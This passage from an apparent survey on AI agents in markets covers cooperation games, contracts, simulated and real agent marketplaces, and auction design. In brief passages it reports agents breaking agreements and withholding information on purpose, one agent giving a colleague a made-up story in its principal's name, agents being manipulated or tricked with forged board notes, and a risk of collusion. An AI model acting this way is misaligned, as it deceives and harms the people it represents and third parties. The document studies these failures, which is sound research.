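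Suppose half of a population always defects and half plays tit for tat, in ten-round matches with the usual payoffs. Defectors average 12 points per match and tit for tat averages 19.5, so tit for tat's share rises from 50% to 68% in one step and keeps growing. If tit for tat started below about 6%, its players would meet each other too rarely, and the defectors would take over.

After 1,000 steps, the average score without an added rule fell from 0.072 to 0.021, because selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. The score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracting and 1.000 with mediation. The choice between these three rules may therefore matter less once users have moved to the more successful models. That would favor repetition, which needs neither a trusted mediator nor anyone to collect payments. The researchers could not run this test for reputation,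 because agents change partners every round and there is no fixed table of payoffs between pairs of models.

But no model changed its behavior during this simulation. Selection only changed how common each of the six models was, and their developers hadn't built any of them to exploit these rules. A seventh agent designed to exploit them might spread instead.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

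Before CoopEval found that models defect without added rules, two studies had linked defection to reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, while o1, an early reasoning model from the same company, cooperated in 16. These models differ in other ways too, so the researchers also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned. In a public goods game, it contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps.

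Groups of four then played ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. A principal who compared the two models within one group would choose o1, and if every principal did so, they would all be worse off.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a 15-round game with seven agents. In each round, agents first chose whether to join a group whose members could reward each other or spend one token to take three from a free-rider. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to a common pot. Non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. One reasoning model, o1-mini, joined the group that could reward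 and punish only 28% of the time. Punishing uses up an agent's own tokens, so each agent gains by leaving it to others, which creates a second social dilemma.

The link between reasoning and defection has exceptions. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 trials even with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, cooperated in 3. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected without using a reasoning mode. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train most models on written reasoning, so turning off the reasoning mode no longer restores the older behavior.

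Defection in these games is the correct choice for an agent instructed to maximize its own points in a single round, so it isn't a failure of reasoning. When models cooperated under CoopEval's added rules, most of their stated reasons were also about self-interest, which suggests that the same kind of calculation can lead to cooperation if the rules reward it.

Better incentives may not be enough to make agents cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help their group by sharing information without giving anything up themselves. Some models withheld it anyway and treated it as something to bargain with. Their written reasoning suggested that they did this deliberately, not because they misunderstood the task.

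### Cooperation between similar agents

Two agents that run on the same model have another possible reason to cooperate. If they nearly always make the same decision, an agent that defects should expect its partner to defect too. Suppose both plan to cooperate, and one considers switching to defection. If there is an 80% chance that its partner would make the same switch, defecting earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, which is less than the 3 it gets by cooperating.

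Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it because an agent's choice is evidence about what its partner will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't influence the partner, and defection earns more whatever the partner does.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100% before they played a prisoner's dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of their shift to cooperation was complete by 60 to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten trials, and never at the highest scores.

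The source of the similarity score had little effect on whether the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Someone could therefore invent a high score to get such a model to cooperate, then exploit it. Models also overestimated their similarity to others. On a set of hard exam questions, their answers differed so much that a score based on actual agreement led to almost no cooperation. When each model instead judged similarity by reading the other's answers and explanations, the scores were much higher and the models recovered about 62% of the possible gain.

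Similarity scores based on agreement about moral questions recovered about 73% of the gain. Kundu and colleagues rank this second among CoopEval's rules, just above mediation. But they tested the scores only in the prisoner's dilemma and compared the result with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediation scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, so the similarity scores would rank fourth.

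### Who keeps the gain from a contract

Researchers studied contracts between reinforcement learning agents before they studied them between language models. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a set of payments and any other agent can veto it. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, for example, an agent could offer to pay others for each piece of waste they removed. The paper proves that if the proposer has a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total payoff. This result is stronger than CoopEval's theorem, which shows only that a good equilibrium exists.

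The agents also had to learn what each contract was worth. Standard training was enough in the prisoner's dilemma but did worse in Clean Up with four or eight agents. Results improved when agents first practiced under randomly chosen contracts and then learned which ones to propose.

The proof implies that the proposer can keep nearly all the gain from cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, the agents get 1 each without a contract, and cooperating triples their total to 6. The proposer can combine the payment of 2.5 for defecting with a signing fee of 1.99. The other agent then gets 1.01, slightly more than it would get by refusing, and the proposer gets 4.99. Limiting payments would make the split fairer but might reduce the total. Letting several agents make proposals can also lead to equilibria with less than the largest possible total.

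CoopEval's contracts attach the same payment to a move no matter who makes it, so the payments cancel out when everyone cooperates. Its high scores for contracting therefore don't show that agents would share the gain if they could write any contract they liked.

### Broken contracts and missing outsiders

Christoffersen and colleagues point out that their agents can't break a contract, because signing it changes their rewards directly. CoopEval also made every payment automatically. Smart contracts can do the same for moves on a blockchain, but most business agreements need somebody to carry them out.

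Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested contracts without automatic enforcement. A customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several simulated weeks with changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Language models broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes, and they kept doing so when the contracts were made easier to fulfill. Instructions or institutional incentives not to break agreements reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less. CoopEval's score of 0.801 therefore measures contracting with perfect enforcement, and an operator without such enforcement should expect a lower score.

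Enforcement can also depend on interpretation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a board game in which two agents need each other's colored chips to reach a goal. In one version, software turns their agreement into code that transfers chips automatically. In another, a separate language model rereads the whole negotiation each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move. Negotiated contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. The agents did poorly when one could finish alone and the other needed help, since the stronger agent has less reason to agree.

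Other rules may suit markets where agents can cheat. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a test in a marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly punishments or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. CoopEval didn't test punishments or courts, and it tried only one or two versions of each rule it tested. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes the ranking as a starting point and says other versions of the rules could change it.

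CoopEval also counted only the players' payoffs. If the two agents in the contract above were competing shops and cooperating meant keeping prices high, the payment of 2.5 would punish whichever shop cut its prices. The contract would score just as well even though it enforced a cartel. Replicator dynamics would make this worse by favoring the models that colluded most reliably. An evaluator would notice this only if the score included the customers' losses. Tewolde says work is under way on whether these rules also help agents collude.

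### Mechanism cards

AI companies often publish model cards, which describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. Tewolde proposes a similar document for rules, called a mechanism card. It would list what the rules need to work, the formal guarantees, the exact version tested, the results and any safety failures.

The list of requirements may be the most useful part, because it can rule out the highest-scoring option. Contracting needs someone who can observe every move and collect payments, and mediation needs a third party that all the agents trust with their decisions. A forum where anonymous agents trade favors may have neither, and if agents can change their names freely, repetition and reputation won't work well there either. For this reason, Tewolde expects that no single rule will be best everywhere. The list could also include how easily agents can understand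 the rules, which Tewolde suggests may explain why contracts did better than reputation.

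## From simulated marketplaces to trials with people

In most of the tests described so far, the evaluator decided what each outcome was worth. An agent acting for a real person has to find out what that person wants, often from a short conversation, and only the person can confirm whether it understood. A trial with real people can therefore test how well agents represent them, using goods they actually want.

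Tomašev and colleagues call an agent economy "permeable" if it is closely connected to the human one. Trials with people are permeable, so mistakes cost someone money, and evaluators keep the trials small. Simulated marketplaces are sealed off from the human economy, so they are a sensible place to start.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation in which each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and agua fresca and has free parking. The assistant doesn't know which restaurants qualify or what they charge, and the service agents don't know the customer's budget. The agents can search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay.

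In this marketplace, the assistant first has to find a suitable partner, whereas agents in a negotiation tournament are already paired. The Microsoft researchers invented all the customers and businesses (Mexican restaurants and contractors), so they could compare what customers got with the best possible result.

The strongest models tested came close to the highest possible welfare, but only under ideal search conditions. Results got much worse as the market grew. A low score may therefore come from the platform's search function rather than the agent. To find out, an evaluator can run the same agents twice, once with the ordinary search and once with a search that always returns the most suitable businesses.

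Every model also strongly favored the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by replying a second sooner than by improving its food or lowering its prices. A platform could hold all proposals for a minute and deliver them together in random order, though assistants might then favor whichever was listed first.

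The models were also vulnerable to manipulation. In a simulation, the evaluator knows every menu and price and can tell when a persuasive message has led an assistant to a worse restaurant. A real customer might never learn that there was a better one. These results are from October 2025, and newer models may be less biased or harder to manipulate.

### A simulated town in Nepal

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, had 100 agents live in a simulated town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change. The software recorded every rupee, so the researchers could follow money from tourists to businesses to workers. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

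The main test compares runs in which tourists arrived at a constant low rate with runs in which they arrived at a constant high rate. The researchers describe this test as a twelvefold demand shock.

| | 0.5 tourists per hour | 6 tourists per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales, out of 762 | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
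| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.19 |

More businesses made sales, and each sold more, but almost none of the extra money reached the workers. Wages fell from 90% to 20% of revenue. The small differences in wages and repricing could easily be due to chance.

The agents hardly ever tried to do what we would expect of busy restaurants in a human town, which is to raise prices and perhaps pay more for staff. Only about 18 of the roughly 28,000 actions in a run changed a price. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation's menu prices to be slow to change, and they can't separate the effect of that design from the agents' own passivity. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages, but have not tested whether this would help. The platform also capped the number of conversations, and about 97% of invitations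 to talk failed, so workers may have had little chance to ask for a raise.

In another test, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 agents chosen at random. Thirteen simulated days later, 96.7% of the resulting gap in wealth remained. The 20 agents had spent only about 200 rupees more than the others, or 4% of the grant. Regmi and colleagues contrast this with human households, which typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because studies of people often last several months. It's also unclear what the agents should have bought. People with spare cash usually have something they want to buy, but these agents had no principals to buy things for.

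The results depended heavily on the model. When the researchers replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b, another open model, median wealth fell by 23% and every other outcome they compared also changed. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, although the researchers tested this with only six pairs of runs. The simulation's length also mattered. After two weeks, the agents' wealth rankings had a correlation of 0.96 with their starting order, which suggests a society with little mobility. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the only 26-week run.

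### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial with real people and belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office each got a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then advertised and haggled in ordinary language on the messaging service Slack, and could not ask the employees for approval.

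Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants didn't know which market was real until they had completed a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

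The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The 95% ranges are approximations calculated from Anthropic's published p-values.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of Opus | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 percentage points | −0.2 to +13.5 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
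| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | −0.3 to +0.7 |

The average item sold for $20.05, so the price effects of about $2.50 a deal are roughly an eighth of a typical price. People averaged 5.4 deals each in the real market, and a weaker agent would cost someone with that many deals roughly $13.

In Anthropic's most striking example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Most differences were much smaller. Across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, the average gap was $3.64. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two groups of deals involved different items.

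Anthropic assigned models to people at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with. Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder, and Anthropic notes that this could make the price effects look too large. But finding good opportunities is part of an agent's job, so a principal would want a test to count it.

The two price effects nearly cancel. If the seller and the buyer both switched from Haiku to Opus, the expected price would rise by only $0.23, assuming the effects add up. On price alone, choosing an agent can therefore resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by upgrading, but if both upgrade, they pay for more expensive agents and end up with almost the same price. Both could still benefit if stronger agents made more worthwhile deals, but there is little sign of that here. The other three markets averaged 199 deals each, more than the real one, so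 the mixed markets probably didn't have fewer deals in total. Many of Opus's extra deals may have been ones that people with Haiku would otherwise have made.

### Unequal results and equal ratings

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Among the people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realize they are worse off.

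This is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, a 17 to 11 split could be due to chance, but it could also occur if 70% of people in general preferred the Opus result. The range for satisfaction includes an improvement of 0.7 points, which would be quite noticeable on a seven-point scale.

The fairness averages could also hide differences. If 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller, participants might give a 3 when Opus sold to Haiku and a 5 when Opus bought from Haiku. Both models would average 4, even though everyone had noticed which side got the worse deal. Asking "Was this deal unfair to you?" would avoid the problem.

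People may also have good reasons to prefer the results of a weaker agent. Someone who paid $3 too much for a lamp they love may be happier than someone who got a bargain on a lamp they merely like. But participants in the survey saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, so they could notice a bad price more easily than an ordinary customer, who would see only one.

Anthropic also found no statistically significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices in their interviews, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, with a 95% range from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so a saving as large as the one from having Opus is still possible. People chose their own instructions, and those who chose aggressive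 ones may have differed in other ways.

This doesn't contradict the MIT competition, where the agents differed only in their prompts, because people wrote those prompts to win. Project Deal's participants mostly described a style for their agents. One asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent played the part throughout.

### Measuring how well an agent represents someone

One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The agent had guessed their taste correctly but didn't know they had no need for another. Judged by price alone, the purchase would be a success if the snowboard was cheap. Another agent, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented a story about having just moved house. The visit went well, but the agent had given a colleague false information in its principal's name.

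Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured more directly how well agents represented people. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's.

They did this by checking, for each pair of books, whether the agent and its principal preferred the same one. Ten books make 45 pairs. The agents agreed with their principals on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45, while random guessing would match on 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

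The figure is hard to judge without other comparisons. An agent that ignored the conversation and ranked books by general popularity might also do better than chance. The highest achievable score is probably below 100%, because people don't always rank things the same way twice. If a person's rankings a week apart agreed on only 80% of pairs, we couldn't expect an agent to do much better. An evaluator could easily measure both the popularity baseline and the consistency of people's rankings.

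The measure also weights all pairs equally. Reversing someone's first and second choices counts against an agent as much as reversing their ninth and tenth, although a person who will take home one book cares mainly about the top of the list. An evaluator could also report how often the agent's first choice is among the person's top three, which would happen 30% of the time by chance.

Once the people have ranked the goods, the evaluator can separate bad information from bad trading. Suppose the best possible set of trades would give people their second choice on average. If the agents traded perfectly but relied on their own flawed estimates of those rankings, people would get their fourth choice on average. In the actual market, the goods they get rank 4.5 on average. Bad information then accounts for two of the 2.5 places lost, and poor trading for the other half place. In Project Swap,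 Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that most of the shortfall came from what they didn't know about their principals, so longer interviews might help more than better bargaining.

The researchers then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's on the same question, because the researchers varied the instructions themselves. Reruns also require no extra time from participants, since the researchers can score every new version using the participants' original rankings.

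Instructions still had some effect. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This served the aim of the event, but it isn't clear that each principal would have agreed. An evaluator could ask people beforehand how far down their list they would go to help someone else, then count any larger concession as a failure to represent them.

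The article also reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers reconcile a client's interests with a fair result. Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Evaluators could then check the agent's concessions against that document.

### Designing a trial with people

The evaluator should record people's preferences before the agents trade and keep part of that record from the agents. Otherwise, people may decide afterwards that they wanted whatever they got, such as a free book.

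Next, the evaluator should assign models at random. If people chose their own, those who paid for a stronger agent might also have more valuable things to sell, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent caused their higher earnings. It's even better to give each person one model in the first market and the other in the second. Project Deal randomly assigned models anew in each market, so only 28 of the 61 people who ranked their results had used both models. Giving everyone the opposite model in the second mixed market would have more than doubled that number without adding participants.

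Parallel markets are necessary because agents in the same market affect each other. Once one agent has bought the only bicycle, the others can't, so the results for 69 people in one market aren't 69 independent observations. To learn what happens when everyone upgrades, an evaluator also needs to compare whole markets, such as one with only Haiku and one with only Opus. Project Deal had no all-Haiku market, so the estimate of $0.23 depends on adding two separate effects.

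Finally, the evaluator should measure results separately from satisfaction. For each deal, they can record how much better the price was than the person's limit and how highly the person had ranked the item, then ask how satisfied the person is. Before asking about satisfaction, the evaluator could show a random half of the people what the other model achieved, to find out whether people don't notice a bad deal or don't mind one. If only that half is dissatisfied, the others probably hadn't noticed.

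### Friendly colleagues and small stakes

Everyone in Project Deal and Project Swap worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Those in Project Deal had volunteered, and participants were probably more comfortable with AI agents than most people, so the 46% who said they would pay for such a service are weak evidence of wider demand. Participants also had to keep working together, and one told Claude it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Strangers, or companies whose profits depended on it, might have bargained harder.

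The stakes were low too. Half of the items in Project Deal sold for $12 or less, and in Project Swap the worst likely outcome was getting a dull book. Someone who hardly notices losing $3 on a lamp might check the terms much more closely when buying a car or signing a rental contract.

Neither trial put the agents under much pressure from people trying to exploit them. Anthropic says it did not make Project Deal's market especially competitive, and it warns that agents in real markets may face attempts to extract private information or plant hidden instructions. *Project Vend* (2025), which covers Anthropic's earlier experiments with an AI shopkeeper, describes how employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

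A later version ran in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists dealt with the agent. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts that they twice persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by forging notes from a board meeting that suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Because the test involved people manipulating an agent from 2025, it doesn't show how well current agents would resist each other.

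A future trial could recruit strangers and pay some of them a bonus for every price limit they extracted from another person's agent. The evaluator would have to warn all participants beforehand and refund their losses. People who expect a refund may take less care with their instructions, so the trial would probably underestimate how well agents can protect a principal who has money at risk.

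## Making rules understandable to the parties they bind

A principal with money at risk can avoid some dangers by understanding a market's rules before sending an agent into it. When the parties' interests conflict, they can't rely on one competent person to check the rules for everyone, as they could if they all wanted the same thing, because whoever explains the rules may gain from explaining them badly. Each party then has to judge for itself whether the rules, or a rival's agent, could hurt it.

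Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, mentions that Google's advertising materials once appeared to imply that its auction for advertising slots was strategy-proof. It was not, because an advertiser could sometimes gain by bidding less than a click was worth to it. Each winner pays the next bid below its own for every click. Suppose the top slot brings 200 clicks and the second slot 180, and an advertiser who values a click at $10 faces rival bids of $4 and $2. Bidding $10 wins the top slot at $4 a click, for a gain of $1,200. Bidding $3 wins the second slot at $2 a click, for a gain of $1,440, so an advertiser who believed the materials and bid $10 would gain $240 less.

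### Obvious strategy-proofness

Even when a mechanism is strategy-proof, participants may not see why. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values an item at $10 should bid $10. But depending on the rival bids, a bid of $11 might win the item for $3, and a bid of $10 might win nothing. To see that the extra dollar never helps, the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case. If the highest rival bid is below $10, both bids win at the same price. If it is above $11, both lose. If it is between $10 and $11, only the $11 bid wins, and the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them.

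An ascending clock auction doesn't require this reasoning. The winner pays the price at which the last rival quit. If the item is worth $10 to a bidder, quitting at $6 earns nothing, while planning to stay until $10 earns nothing at worst and may earn a profit. Once the price passes $10, staying in can't earn a profit and may lose money.

Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the point where it first differs from any alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person who can't reason case by case could recognize as best.

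In theory, the bidder with the highest value wins in either auction and pays the second-highest value. Li compared the two auctions in a laboratory with 144 students in groups of four. To rule out familiarity with ordinary auctions as an explanation, each group then played a version with a hidden surcharge of up to $3. In a third game, players took turns to receive one of four cash prizes. They either submitted a ranked list in advance or picked a prize when their turn came. Only the second version is obviously strategy-proof.

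| Game and measure | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or live picks |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, rounds 1–5: average error in price | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction, rounds 6–10: average error in price | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Surcharge auction, rounds 1–5: average error in price | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Surcharge auction, rounds 6–10: average error in price | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes: games with a wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |

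The winner of an ordinary auction could expect a profit of about $4 with perfect play, and the early errors under sealed bids were twice that. Small stakes don't seem to explain the mistakes. When Li multiplied the prizes by twelve and had new groups play once, 40% of the games with lists still had the wrong outcome, compared with 8% of the games with live picks.

### What the clock changes

Li's clock auction differs from the sealed one in several ways, and obviousness may not be the one that matters most. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, discusses a later experiment in which Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested these differences separately. In one version, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock carry them out. This version isn't obviously strategy-proof, yet it removed about half of the gap in errors between the sealed and full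 clock auctions. Letting people bid live, which makes the clock auction obviously strategy-proof in Li's sense, removed another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Letting bidders see rivals drop out removed almost 40%, although this information shouldn't affect anyone's bid.

Zhang's explanation is that a clock leads people to compare neighboring bids. Suppose bids must be whole dollars, a tie means no sale, and a bidder values the item at $3.50. To compare a bid of $4 with one of $7, the bidder must consider highest rival bids of $4, $5 and $6. To compare $4 with $3, the bidder need only consider a highest rival bid of $3, where bidding $4 wins the item for $3, a gain of 50 cents. With a clock, bidders face a comparison like this at every price. Zhang acknowledges that people may instead have learned from seeing the results of their bids.

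Better wording alone may not achieve the same effect. Zhang cites an experiment in which researchers described the sealed auction as a menu of prices, which did not change how people bid. A task can also be obviously strategy-proof in the formal sense and still be hard. A Sudoku puzzle with one solution and a prize for solving it qualifies, because every wrong answer earns nothing and the right one earns the prize. Evaluators therefore have to watch people use a rule to find out whether they understand it.

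### Clocks and language models

Shah and colleagues made the same comparison with language-model bidders. GPT-4o's bids were off by an average of 10.7% in the sealed auction and 0.8% in the clock auction, while people's were off by 9.3% and 3.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error fell from 9.6% to 5.7%. But in the sealed auction, about 80% of people's errors were bids above their value, while 92% of GPT-4o's were below it. Overbidding tends to raise the seller's revenue and underbidding to lower it, so a seller who tested a switch to a clock auction only on GPT-4o could expect revenue to rise, when it would fall with human bidders.

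A change of wording helped some models, whereas the menu description did not help people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid more accurately when the researchers told them to think of a sealed bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising-clock auction. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not, but it had less room to improve.

All of these models are old. GPT-5-mini, the most capable of those tested, was off by only 1.4% in the sealed auction, so a clock auction could reduce its error only slightly. The format may hardly affect a strong agent's bid, but it can still affect whether the agent's principal sees that the bid was right, because "stay in until the price reaches your limit" is easier to check than a case-by-case argument for a sealed bid.

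### Neural networks that design auctions

The auctions discussed so far sell one item under rules that can be stated in a sentence. Economists have known since 1981 which auction maximizes revenue for a single item. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the exact revenue-maximizing auction for several different items is still unknown, even in fairly simple settings. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to design multi-item auctions.

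RegretNet, from 2019, started this line of work. The network takes all the bids as input and determines who gets which items and what they pay. Its designers trained it to raise revenue while keeping regret low, where regret is what a bidder could gain by lying about their values. A strategy-proof auction has zero regret, but RegretNet only approaches zero, so a bidder who wants to know whether honesty is safe has to trust somebody's measurement of the regret.

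Later designs avoid this by learning a menu of options and prices. Suppose a seller offers one bidder item A for 0.6, both items for 1.0, or no items at no charge. The bidder values A at 0.7 and B at 0.5. Buying A alone gains 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and buying both gains 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. The bidder only has to pick the option with the largest gain. If it instead reports its values and lets the auction pick, lying can't lower a price. Claiming that B is worth only 0.3 would make the auction choose A alone, and the bidder would gain 0.1 instead of 0.2.

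With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on what the others report but never on that bidder's own report. A second-price auction works this way because each bidder in effect chooses between buying the item at the highest rival bid and getting nothing. In *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that every strategy-proof mechanism in which nobody loses by taking part is equivalent to a set of such menus, and that any mechanism equivalent to such a set is strategy-proof. Their model assumes that the seller can supply as many copies of each good as bidders want. If there is only one copy, two bidders may both choose it. GemNet, a menu-based design from 2024, adjusts its learned prices after training to prevent this.

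Menus can become too long to use. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a buyer values each of ten goods at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The seller's best rule is to charge 1 for each good, but a menu needs 1,024 lines to express it, one for each possible bundle, including the empty one. MenuNet, an earlier system that learns a menu, earned 81% of the best possible revenue. Ma and colleagues' system learned a pricing formula instead and earned more than 98%.

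That formula is a neural network. A bidder can look up the price of any bundle but can't read the formula as it would read a short menu. The researchers restricted the formula's shape so that standard optimization methods can find the best choice, and an agent could easily run those methods. The agent's principal would know that honesty was safe, but not why the prices were set as they were.

### Auditing a claim of strategy-proofness

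You et al. checked the published regret of three learned auctions. The table shows their results for three bidders and ten items, where each bidder values each item at between 0 and 1.

| Auction | Reported regret | Regret found | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's true regret was at least 70 times the reported figure. It also had the highest revenue, but that figure is based on honest bids, even though bidders could gain a good deal by lying.

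The original checks missed these gains because of how they searched for lies. A typical search starts from a random false report and adjusts it in small steps as long as the bidder's profit rises. With ten items, it can easily stop at a mediocre lie and miss a much better one. RegretFormer's measured regret rose 28-fold when You and colleagues just switched to the search settings from ALGnet's paper. Their own method first finds the best lie about each item separately, then starts the search from those lies and from their combination. In a larger test of ALGnet, with five bidders, it found as much regret in 1.2 hours as an intensive random search did in 217 hours.

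An auditor can test a claim that an auction is strategy-proof without searching for a bidder's best lie. The auditor holds the other bids fixed, enters many reports for one bidder, and records what that bidder gets and pays each time. If one report gets item A for 0.60 and another gets it for 0.55, the auction isn't strategy-proof, because a bidder whose honest report leads to paying 0.60 would do better to submit the other one. If each outcome's price stays the same across reports, the auditor still has to check that an honest report gets the bidder its best option at those prices.

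When a claim rests on measured regret, the auditor should first test the search on an auction with a known flaw, such as a first-price auction, where honest bidding earns nothing. If the search finds no profitable lie there, its failure to find one in another auction isn't good evidence that none exists. Even a good search gives only a lower bound on regret because it may miss a more profitable lie, just as a partial search for better replies can't confirm an equilibrium.

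The auditor should also report the worst cases. If a bidder can gain 0.5 by lying in one case out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, average regret is only 0.005, close to the figure first reported for RegretFormer. An agent that learns to recognize those cases can exploit all of them.

Strategy-proofness also applies only to bidders acting alone. If two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 100 and 60, the second can agree to stay out in return for part of the 60 that the first then saves. A search that changes one bidder's report at a time will never find this collusion.

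### Agents that read each other's code

Reading the code of a rival's agent might protect a party from that agent, which understanding the rules doesn't do. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching to a different program.

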